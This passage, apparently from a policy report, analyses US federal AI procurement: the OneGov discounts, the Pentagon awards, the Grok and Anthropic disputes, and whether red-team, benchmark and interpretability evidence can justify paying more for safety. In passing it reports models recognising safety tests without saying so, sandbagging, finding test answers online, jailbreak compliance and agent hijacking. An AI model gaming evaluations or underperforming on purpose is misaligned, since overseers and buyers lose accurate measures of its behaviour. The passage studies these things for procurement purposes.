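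Agencies didn't have to choose anyway. For $2.89 an agency could have ordered all four.

When a vendor charges a near-zero price such as $1, it also can't recover the cost of a $300,000 red-team exercise from that sale. It has to expect a return from later sales, which depend on how agencies choose when the offer ends. If agencies compare the products again, good safety evidence could help a vendor win. But if they keep whichever product their staff already use, a vendor would do better to spend the money on training and support, which xAI and Anthropic both included in their offers.

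Procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman expects habit to matter a great deal. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* quotes her telling an audience that "most people just stay with whatever it is" because switching is such a hassle. In a March 2026 paper, she argued that the low introductory price hides later problems, such as dependence on the product and a weaker negotiating position. She also noted that the Federal Acquisition Regulation warns against below-cost prices meant to win a foothold.

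With the 2026 prices, agencies can again weigh price against quality. If an agency's usage would cost $1 million at list price with either OpenAI or Anthropic, the agency would pay $500,000 for ChatGPT or $600,000 for Claude after the discounts. Claude would cost 20 percent more and, under the same formula, would need a 6.7-point lead on quality to win.

Real comparisons will be more complicated because list prices differ and models may use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Claude would become the cheaper product if it needed 20 percent fewer tokens than expected, but the price gap would more than double if it needed 20 percent more. An official can't easily justify a premium for safety without knowing how large it is, but Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports a warning from the research firm Gartner that costs are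 hard to predict because vendors don't make clear how they count and bill tokens.

Cheaper usage does not guarantee a competition either. Wilkinson's article links to FedScoop's coverage of a Department of Health and Human Services award to Anthropic that was sole-source, meaning it was made without competing offers.

### Four defense agreements with the same ceiling

In June 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military and office work. In July, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling.

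All four deals were prototype other transactions, according to The Decoder. Contract records confirm this for OpenAI (HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*) and Anthropic (HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*). Other transactions are agreements the department makes outside most ordinary procurement rules, so the Part 15 duty to publish every evaluation factor doesn't apply.

Both records describe the award as "competed" through a program solicitation, a general invitation to propose work, but list the number of bidders as "not applicable." CDAO may therefore have compared proposals, but its announcement gives no selection criteria. It explains the awards by citing the companies' talent and technology, and the need for defense buying to "move at the speed of emerging technology and operational necessity."

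The companies don't seem to have differed on price. OpenAI and Anthropic each received an initial commitment of $1,999,998, about 1 percent of the $200 million in the headlines, which was a limit on possible spending. The department had in effect bought two small trials. OpenAI's record still showed only about $2 million committed at the end of March 2026, although the department may have paid for other work under separate agreements.

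Buying several trials can be a good way to gather evidence before a larger purchase. The department could have tested all four companies' systems on the same tasks and given further work to the safest or most capable. It has not published results from any such comparison.

The choice of xAI drew the most criticism. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes a former Pentagon contracting official as saying that xAI's award "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering the other companies for months. Warren, a Democrat, asked whether Musk's earlier role in the Trump administration had influenced the decision, but her questions don't establish that it did.

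### Grok's lost deal and its return

The clearest reported case of safety concerns affecting a federal AI deal involves Grok and civilian agencies. xAI representatives met GSA staff on June 4, 2025, and FedScoop later found an xAI service agreement marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25." In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI apologized and blamed a change to its code.

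GSA announced deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August, but not with xAI. WIRED reported, citing two sources, that GSA had planned a similar deal for Grok and dropped it because of the posts. GSA did not confirm this. It told FedScoop that it was treating all companies equally and that a model's absence was not a final decision.

If WIRED's sources were right, xAI lost a deal it had almost secured because of Grok's behavior. But the evidence was a public scandal, which any official could understand without reading a test report. The reported loss fits the survey of Finnish and German procurement officials, who reacted more strongly to bad experiences with a company than to good ones.

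The setback was brief. On September 25, seven weeks after OpenAI's deal, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents. This was the lowest price and longest term of any OneGov AI offer at the time. The announcement includes no test results. Particle.news' *GSA Clears xAI’s Grok 4 for Federal Use in 42-Cent OneGov Deal*, a summary of other news coverage, mentions internal testing that found Grok 4 suitable under GSA's guidelines. This is weak evidence on its own, though it would match the process Whitman had described.

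Grok was still absent from USAi when GSA announced the deal and remained absent in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) attributes this largely to safety concerns, citing people familiar with the matter. GSA thus seems to have applied a stricter standard to its own platform than to its list of discounts. According to Fortune (2025), a GSA spokesperson had stressed that no single deal was a final endorsement, which suggests the agency expected buyers to judge safety for themselves.

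The Journal also describes four internal reviews of Grok.

| Reviewer | Reported concerns | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency, in a classified review in November 2024 | Security problems that other models, including Claude, did not have | Some parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok |
| CDAO, during the Biden administration | Too little red-teaming by xAI, weak guardrails, and training data that was hard to trace | CDAO declined to use Grok |
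| The Pentagon's responsible AI team | Safety problems and a possible conflict with government ethics and standards | The team sent memos to its superiors, and the Pentagon went ahead with Grok |
| A GSA team that studies AI | A "tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" | The team sent its report to top GSA officials, and Grok kept its OneGov price |

The people who described CDAO's earlier refusal named inadequate red-teaming as one of the reasons, so a company's inadequate testing of its product may have helped keep it out of defense work for a while. CDAO later gave xAI an agreement in July 2025, under a new administration.

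It is hard to tell why the answer changed. The officials in charge may have cared less about safety, or more about having several suppliers. They may also have thought Grok had improved, since the National Security Agency's review predated Grok 3 and Grok 4. Most of the Journal's account relies on anonymous sources, and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Josh Gruenbaum, who led GSA's purchasing arm, said on the record that the agency rigorously evaluates AI models, including xAI's, and had followed its procedures.

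The "unguarded configuration" in GSA's finding presumably means the model without the instructions and filters that an agency would normally add. Grok could do badly in that test and still be acceptable inside a well-built product, just as Ash and Birch got different results from the same underlying model. But a model that needs more protection leaves an agency more exposed if the added filters fail.

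Weak guardrails may even appeal to some buyers. The Journal reported that officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which makes it useful in war games. A defense evaluator could record that behavior as a weakness in one purchase and a strength in another.

In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly agreed to let Grok into classified systems. In a letter the following month, Warren (2026) asked the defense secretary whether the department had tested or evaluated Grok, and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems other agencies had raised. She also asked for a copy of the agreement.

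### Anthropic's limits on use

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic's usage guidelines prohibit customers from using it to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models in all lawful scenarios, which xAI accepted and Anthropic refused. Tension between the Pentagon and Anthropic grew after the military used Claude in its January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's former president. According to Futurism, the final break came when Anthropic refused to remove two ethical guardrails.

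President Trump then directed the government to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology." GSA removed the company from USAi and from its schedules. GSA administrator Edward Forst cited national security, alignment and trust as reasons for the decision. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk," and OpenAI won a contract to provide models for classified operations, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

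This case concerns a restriction on use, not safety evidence, though people could easily read it as the government punishing a company for being safe. A restriction on use is a term of the deal that limits what the customer may do with the product. Safety evidence concerns how the product behaves, for example whether it leaks records or helps with an attack when someone tricks it. Whether a company's terms are strict or permissive doesn't show how well its model behaves or how well it was tested.

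Suppose Cedar won't let the benefits agency use its assistant to investigate fraud, but the agency's solicitation requires that use. Cedar's offer fails a material requirement, so evaluators would record a deficiency. Its score of 998 out of 1,000 on the leak test wouldn't make up for the deficiency, and the agency could reject Cedar without judging its assistant unsafe.

Accounts of the dispute do not report that Claude failed a Pentagon test. The Journal reported that a National Security Agency review found problems in Grok that it did not find in Claude, which suggests the opposite. AI and security analysts also told the newspaper that the military had depended on Claude because many in the industry considered it more reliable. Claude's reputation may have helped Anthropic win defense work, but the company still lost that work after rejecting the Pentagon's terms.

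If a vendor bars a use because its tests show that the model makes dangerous mistakes there, the restriction is evidence about safety. But a buyer would need to see the tests to distinguish such a technical warning from an ethical or commercial choice.

Anthropic's exclusion from civilian work did not last. By August 2026, FedScoop counted Claude among the OneGov deals in use. GSA and Anthropic announced the new discount on October 27. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude and that weekly users of its government version have grown about eightfold since February. Wilkinson noted the same day that the legal fight with the Pentagon was continuing.

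### What outsiders cannot see

GSA and the Defense Department have not released most of the records of these awards, so the lack of public evidence about safety doesn't prove that officials ignored it. GSA has published its criteria for OneGov offers, but not its negotiations or test results. The Defense Department has not published the evaluation behind its four agreements either. The reviews of Grok became public only because people described them to a reporter, and officials may have reviewed the other companies' models just as closely without anyone leaking the results.

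The public record does not show whether or how safety affected the Defense Department's selection of the four companies. CDAO may have treated safety as a pass/fail requirement that all four met, or scored it alongside technical merit, or safety may have played no part.

Secrecy also weakens the incentive to invest in testing. In an ordinary competition, a company can read the evaluation factors before it bids and can usually get a debriefing if it loses. An AI company looking at these deals can see that Grok returned seven weeks after its rivals' first deal and that Anthropic lost work over its terms of use, but not whether anyone's red-team report made a difference. It therefore has little basis for deciding how much to spend on red-teaming.

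### Whether speed justified these routes

Officials had good reasons to avoid a competition, which defense staff estimated in 2010 could take 18 to 24 months. Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Transportation Department, said in August 2026 that AI capabilities were doubling roughly every seven months (Bennet, 2026, *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies*). At that pace, a model could be well out of date before an agency finished choosing it.

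The low prices also let agencies learn by using the products. In GSA's announcement of the new OpenAI deal, Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try AI before committing to a lengthy acquisition. GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees and saved about $1.4 billion. The savings figure is hard to interpret because agencies might not have bought so many licenses at full price.

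A single buyer can also get better terms than dozens of agencies acting alone. Patrick Newbold, the chief information officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, told FedScoop that using OneGov was a "no-brainer" and asked whether anyone would prefer 50 agencies to negotiate separately for similar services. The same bargaining power could help with safety, since a company that might refuse one agency's request for a red-team report would find it harder to refuse the whole government.

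Critics reply that GSA used this power mainly to lower the price. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, told FedScoop that vendors were trying to get agencies to build their work around one product before the price rose. He also wanted contracts tied to each agency's needs. Tailoring contracts matters for safety because a general agreement can't cover every agency's risks. The benefits agency cares most about leaks between claimants, while another agency might worry more about invented legal citations.

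Tillipman argued that agencies should have used the promotional period to secure good terms and prepare to leave, because their bargaining position would be weaker at renewal. An agency could have asked for its own red-team access during that period, when vendors were competing hard for a foothold. Once its staff have spent a year building projects in one system, a threat to leave over a poor test result is less believable.

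Other critics think some of the products should not have been available at all. More than 30 advocacy groups urged the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal systems, and Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* supported the officials who had raised concerns. According to an essay in Notice & Comment, a legal blog, the government's AI rules require it to suspend Grok until it completes a full safety review. Those rules apply most strictly to high-impact uses, so the argument is stronger for an agency that relies on Grok to decide claims than for one that uses it to edit emails.

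The arguments for speed are strongest when an agency treats early access as a trial. For $2.89, the benefits agency could have tried all four chatbots on invented case files, tested each with the same adversarial prompts, and used what it learned to write a better solicitation. Staff time would have been the main expense. GSA similarly advises agencies on its price list to start with a small group of users and test products in a sandbox before buying on a large scale.

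The trial is much less useful if nobody records the results. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. An agency that had counted leaks during its year of $1 access would now know whether the safer product was worth paying 20 percent more for.

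## Whether safety test results can separate one bidder from another

An official who pays more for an AI product because it is safer has to show that it is. Test results can support that claim if they meet five conditions. They have to differ between the bidders. They have to be comparable, meaning the same test was run on every product under the same settings. The buyer has to be able to check them. They have to stay valid when the vendor changes the model, and they have to be relevant to the job the agency is paying for.

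| Evidence | Differs between bidders? | Comparable? | Can the buyer check it? | Valid after an update? | Bears on the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark score | Less and less among leading models | If one tester runs it on every model | Yes, by rerunning it | Only if someone reruns it | Seldom |
| Vendor's red-team report | Yes | No, because effort varies | Partly, by repeating the attacks | No | If it covers the finished product |
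| Government test of a base model | Not if the bidders share a model | Yes | Partly, since some tests are private | Only if someone reruns it | Sometimes |
| Interpretability study | Yes, but few bidders can supply one | No | Seldom | No | If it improves the product |
| System card | Not if the bidders share a model | No | Seldom | No | Slightly |
| Agency's own test of the finished product | Often | Yes | Yes | Only if the agency reruns it | Yes |

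### Benchmarks wear out

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the same tests on models from several companies. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The benchmarks in this comparison measure capability, but safety benchmarks can also lose their value.

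| Benchmark | What it tests | Lowest of the five scores | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | High school competition mathematics | 97.1% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90.4% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 73.6% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by 4.1 points on GPQA Diamond, but the standard error of that difference is 2.5 points, so chance could explain it. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 17.3 points on PortBench, with a standard error of 4.8 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain that difference.

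The mathematics benchmark used to be much more informative. When CAISI evaluated an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the seven models it compared scored between 58 and 92 percent on the same test. An agency that wrote this benchmark into a solicitation at that time could have later received bids from vendors whose models all scored about 98 percent.

PortBench's scores are probably spread out more because the test is difficult than because it is private. ExploitBench, a public test of writing software attacks, also separated the models widely, with scores from 21 to 57 percent for the four that have a full result. Privacy matters more for whether a score measures real ability. In another study, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved hacking exercises by finding the answers online. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but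 on PortBench, which the model could not have seen in training, CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6.

Test settings can affect scores as much as the choice of model. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five models, so scores from two vendors that chose their own settings may not be comparable.

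A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which researchers found signs that the model had recognized the evaluation without mentioning it. It also reports that models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work scored as safer on benchmarks. Researchers got more accurate measurements by replaying real user conversations. An agency could do the same if it has records of past inquiries.

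### How far models differ on safety

The largest published gap is between Chinese and American models. NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The American models complied with 8 percent. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on, an attack called hijacking.

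In the announcement, the commerce secretary says that "American AI dominates," so readers may want another tester to check the result. But a gap of 86 points is too large to be due to chance or small differences in method. An evaluator could use a result like this to justify paying a substantial premium.

Federal agencies will mostly choose among American models, though, and the gap between those models is much smaller. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12 percent for the American models. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 used 30 malicious hacking requests. In a set of that size, the difference between 5 and 12 percent is about two requests, which could easily be chance. An agency would need about 250 requests per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference that large.

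Hijacking tests may separate leading models better. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers worked with Gray Swan, a security company, to analyze a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, contestants hijacked every model at least once, but succeeded far more often against some models than others. More capable models were not consistently safer, so an agency can't use a high capability score in place of a safety test.

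The two institutes have also tested how well models can carry out cyberattacks. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The scores differ widely, but it isn't obvious whether a buyer should reward a high score or a low one. A military buyer might want the model that is best at carrying out attacks, while the result hardly matters for the benefits agency.

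The same model can also look safe on one test and unsafe on another. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious hacking requests in conversation, but it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building software attacks. An agency that plans to use a model as an agent would learn little from how it responds in chat.

### What a red-team report can and can't prove

The hijacking contest suggests that any current model will fail if enough people attack it for long enough, so a report that lists no successful attacks mainly shows that the testers stopped before they found one.

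The number of times testers try each attack can also change the result. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, raised its average hijacking success rate from 57 to 80 percent just by repeating the same attacks, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI’s findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If Birch's testers tried each attack once and Cedar's tried each one ten times, Cedar's report could look worse even if its assistant was safer.

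Vendor reports are still useful as a source of attacks. In the contest data, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. An agency could therefore take the attacks that succeeded against the most robust bidder's product and run them on every bidder's product. It would have to run them on systems where rival vendors couldn't record them, because procurement rules protect a bidder's confidential methods.

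System cards are harder to compare because they may leave out whole subjects. Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. If an agency compared bidders using their own published results, it would have numbers for other models in these three areas but none for GLM-5.2, and the evaluators could only guess whether Z.ai had left out poor results.

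A frank developer can also disclose the limits of its tests in its system card. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's cards, quotes the card's warning that the company's tests could easily miss subtle sandbagging, which means a model deliberately doing badly on a test. Evaluators should give a developer some credit for such a warning, but they should also trust the test results less because of it.

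### What interpretability can support

Interpretability researchers have become more modest about what they can establish. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand how a model works, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

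Part of Anthropic's reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss a problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tools the company developed to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Lindsey reports that the company uses such tools to monitor its models in use, but that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

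Interpretability methods are better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little." This is a problem for source selection because bidders will submit the studies that found nothing wrong, and they have a strong incentive to leave out the more informative ones that found a fault.

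A bidder can get credit for interpretability more easily when it is part of the product. If Cedar's research led to a monitor that stops leaks, the agency can run its attack prompts with the monitor on and then off. Suppose Cedar's assistant leaks 12 times without the monitor and twice with it. Evaluators can credit the monitor with stopping ten leaks without understanding how it works. They should also count how often it blocks harmless answers. A monitor trained on one version of a model may stop working on the next, so the agency would have to repeat this comparison after an update.

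An agency could also ask a developer whether interpretability work showed that its model had recognized the safety tests as tests. The agency couldn't verify the answer for a closed model, but a yes would be a good reason to discount the test scores.

### What GSA's evaluation suite measures

GSA's USAi platform lets agencies try out and compare AI models. Before GSA lists a model, it checks the model's safety, resistance to attack, and ability to answer questions, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025).

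Once an agency is using the platform, it can take its own measurements. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes a console that records performance, safety data and bias for several commercial models. Agencies can run standard sets of tests, compare the answers side by side, and export the results for internal reviews or outside audits.

Any federal agency may use USAi. Bracken (2026) reports in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* that it was free at first, but agencies have had to pay a platform fee and usage costs since September 2026. Each agency gets its own copy, and GSA allows the agency to use the data its copy collects for its own purposes, including audits and oversight. GSA cannot see the data from another agency's copy. This separation protects agencies' privacy, but it also means one agency's test results don't automatically reach the next buyer.

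Exported scores could count under a published evaluation factor, but they cover commercial models, not the products built on them, so Ash and Birch would get the same score. The suite would be most useful to the agency before it writes its solicitation, when it needs to find out which kinds of failure vary between models.

Other parts of the government are building testing capacity too. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help GSA with evaluation methods for USAi (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). GSA says the two will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. In August, NIST proposed a four-stage method for organizations to design their own AI evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). NIST has also started a voluntary program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, but it says the program's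 first three tasks are in image analysis.

*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models, but that the agency's deputy director would not name the participating companies. A civilian contracting officer probably can't base an award on results from a program that doesn't disclose its participants.

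CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about a month after the model came out, which is fast enough to be useful to buyers. But it can't test every product that every agency considers. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and warns that the results, especially for security and safeguards, might differ on other companies' servers. An agency therefore has to test the service it is going to buy.

### An evaluation factor for a benefits-advice system

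Suppose the benefits agency now wants a system that answers the public's questions about disability benefits. Its main worry is harmful errors, such as telling someone who qualifies that there is no point in applying. The solicitation could include this factor:

> We will ask each system the same 2,000 questions, which we will not disclose. An answer is a harmful error if a person who relied on it could lose money, miss a deadline or give up a valid claim. A system is ineligible if it makes more than 120 harmful errors or refers more than 10 percent of the questions to our staff. For evaluation only, we will subtract $40,000 from the proposed price for each harmful error below 120 that a system avoids, down to 20 errors. The winner's error rate will become a contract requirement. After every model update, we will retest the system before the public uses it.

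The limit on referrals exists because a system that refuses to answer anything makes no harmful errors. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* notes that the word "accuracy" can conceal a tradeoff between two kinds of mistake. Wrongly telling people that they qualify wastes their time, while wrongly telling them that they don't can cost them their income. The definition of a harmful error should cover whichever mistakes the agency wants to reduce.

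The agency bases the $40,000 on two estimates. It expects 100,000 questions of this kind over the life of the contract, so each error in the test represents 50 real ones. It also estimates that each real error will cost $800 in staff time to correct, and 50 times $800 is $40,000. The agency then compares adjusted prices, as in Value Adjusted Total Evaluated Price. Two companies, Elm and Fir, submit bids.

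| | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed price | $6.0 million | $6.9 million |
| Harmful errors in 2,000 answers | 80 | 50 |
| Error rate, with 95 percent confidence interval | 4.0% (3.1% to 4.9%) | 2.5% (1.8% to 3.2%) |
| Credit | $1.6 million | $2.8 million |
| Adjusted price | $4.4 million | $4.1 million |

Fir wins and receives $6.9 million. It charges $900,000 more than Elm, but its 30 fewer test errors correspond to about 1,500 fewer real errors, which are worth $1.2 million to the agency. Elm would have won if the agency had valued avoiding each real error at less than $600. The $1.2 million counts only the agency's own costs, so Fir's credit would be larger if the agency also counted what claimants lose.

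### How sure the agency can be

Fir's lead of 30 errors has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 52, so Fir is almost certainly the safer system. It is less certain that Fir is safer by the 23 errors needed to justify its price. If the agency knew nothing else about the two systems, the chance that Fir is the better buy would be about 75 percent.

A cautious agency might give credit only for the part of the lead it can be sure of. Fir would then get credit for 8 errors, or $320,000, and Elm would win. This rule protects the agency from paying for a lucky result, but it also means rejecting many products that are worth their price. An agency that wants the best result on average should use the measured lead and say so in the solicitation.

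With 8,000 questions and the same error rates, the 75 percent would rise to about 91 percent, but the extra questions would cost roughly $320,000 at the staffing rates below. That is more than they are worth here. The two bids are so close in value that the risk of choosing the wrong one costs the agency only about $67,000 on average, and even a perfect test would be worth no more than that. A 200-question test would be too small, because the expected lead would be three errors, which chance could easily reverse.

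The agency needs a separate rule for retests because results will vary even if the system hasn't changed. If it asks 1,000 questions after each update, Fir should make about 25 harmful errors. If 35 or more counts as a failure, an unchanged system would fail about 3 percent of the time. If an update raised the error rate to Elm's 4 percent, the system would fail about 80 percent of the time.

Fir may also have been lucky in the first test. If its true rate is 3 percent, it will fail about one retest in five without having become worse. The contract should therefore provide for a second set of questions before the agency withholds payment. In the meantime, Fir should keep the earlier version running, which is possible only if the contract guarantees access to it.

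### Time and staff

These hours are rough estimates for two bidders. The agency's benefits specialists would do most of the work.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Write 2,000 questions and correct answers, mostly from past inquiries (20 minutes each) | 667 |
| Have a second specialist check each one (6 minutes each) | 200 |
| Build the test software and connect both systems | 160 |
| Read and mark 4,000 answers, without seeing company names or prices (3 minutes each) | 200 |
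| Analyze the results and write them up | 40 |
| **Total** | **1,267** |

At $100 an hour, the test would cost about $127,000, or roughly 2 percent of either bid. The second check matters because specialists sometimes disagree about what the rules require. The agency should drop any question they can't settle, or it may penalize a system for a correct answer and give the losing bidder good grounds for a protest.

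Four specialists could prepare the questions in about seven weeks, while the agency drafts its solicitation and waits for bids. Connecting the systems, marking the answers and analyzing them would then take about four weeks. Each extra bidder would add more than 100 hours of work, so an agency that expects a dozen bids might give every bidder a short screening test and only the finalists the full test. It would have to describe both stages in the solicitation.

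Retests would take less work if the system runs where Fir can't record the questions. The agency could then reuse 800 old questions, add 200 new ones, and finish in about 150 hours. If Fir can record them, the agency has to write 1,000 new questions every time, which would take nearly 500 hours. With four updates a year, retesting would then take more hours each year than the original test did.

### Large vendors, delay and training to the test

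In this case the agency pays for the test, which helps small companies compete. A factor that rewarded outside red teams and long reports would favor large ones. A small company that rents a good model and adapts it carefully to the benefits rules can beat a large one that offers a standard product, without spending $300,000 on red-teaming. The agency could help newcomers further by publishing 100 practice questions with the correct answers.

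Small companies face more risk after the award. A developer can change a rented model without the vendor's agreement, and a small vendor may not survive months of withheld payments. The agency could reduce this risk by accepting only products built on model versions that the developer promises to keep available for a fixed period. Some vendors won't be able to get this promise, so this only partly answers the objection.

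Delay is a more serious problem for this purchase than the staff cost. Suppose the agency loses $150,000 for every month it goes without the system. A test that added four weeks would then cost nearly $140,000 on top of the $127,000 in staff time, and the total would use up most of the $300,000 by which Fir's adjusted price beats Elm's. The agency should therefore mark the test while other evaluators read the rest of the proposals, which may avoid any delay. If the system is high-impact, the agency has to test it before launch anyway, so much of the work is just done earlier.

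Central testing could save more time. Bracken reports that Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, told agencies in October 2026 that USAi spares them months of acquisition work and repeated trials. Palmer was promoting a service that GSA had just begun to charge for. With USAi, the benefits agency might not have to test the underlying models, but it would still have to write its own questions about disability rules.

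Vendors will prepare for the test, and much of that preparation would be welcome, because a vendor that improves its system's knowledge of disability benefits will also give the public better answers. To keep vendors from neglecting topics they don't expect on the test, the agency can draw its secret questions at random from real inquiries, with names removed, so that vendors have to prepare for the full range of questions the public asks.

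During retests, the agency can compare results on old and new questions. If Fir gets 1 percent of the old questions wrong and 6 percent of the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. The agency should also check a sample of real answers after launch. If it finds 25 harmful errors in 500 answers when it expected about 12 from the test results, the test questions were too easy or too unlike those people really ask, and the agency should replace them before the next retest.
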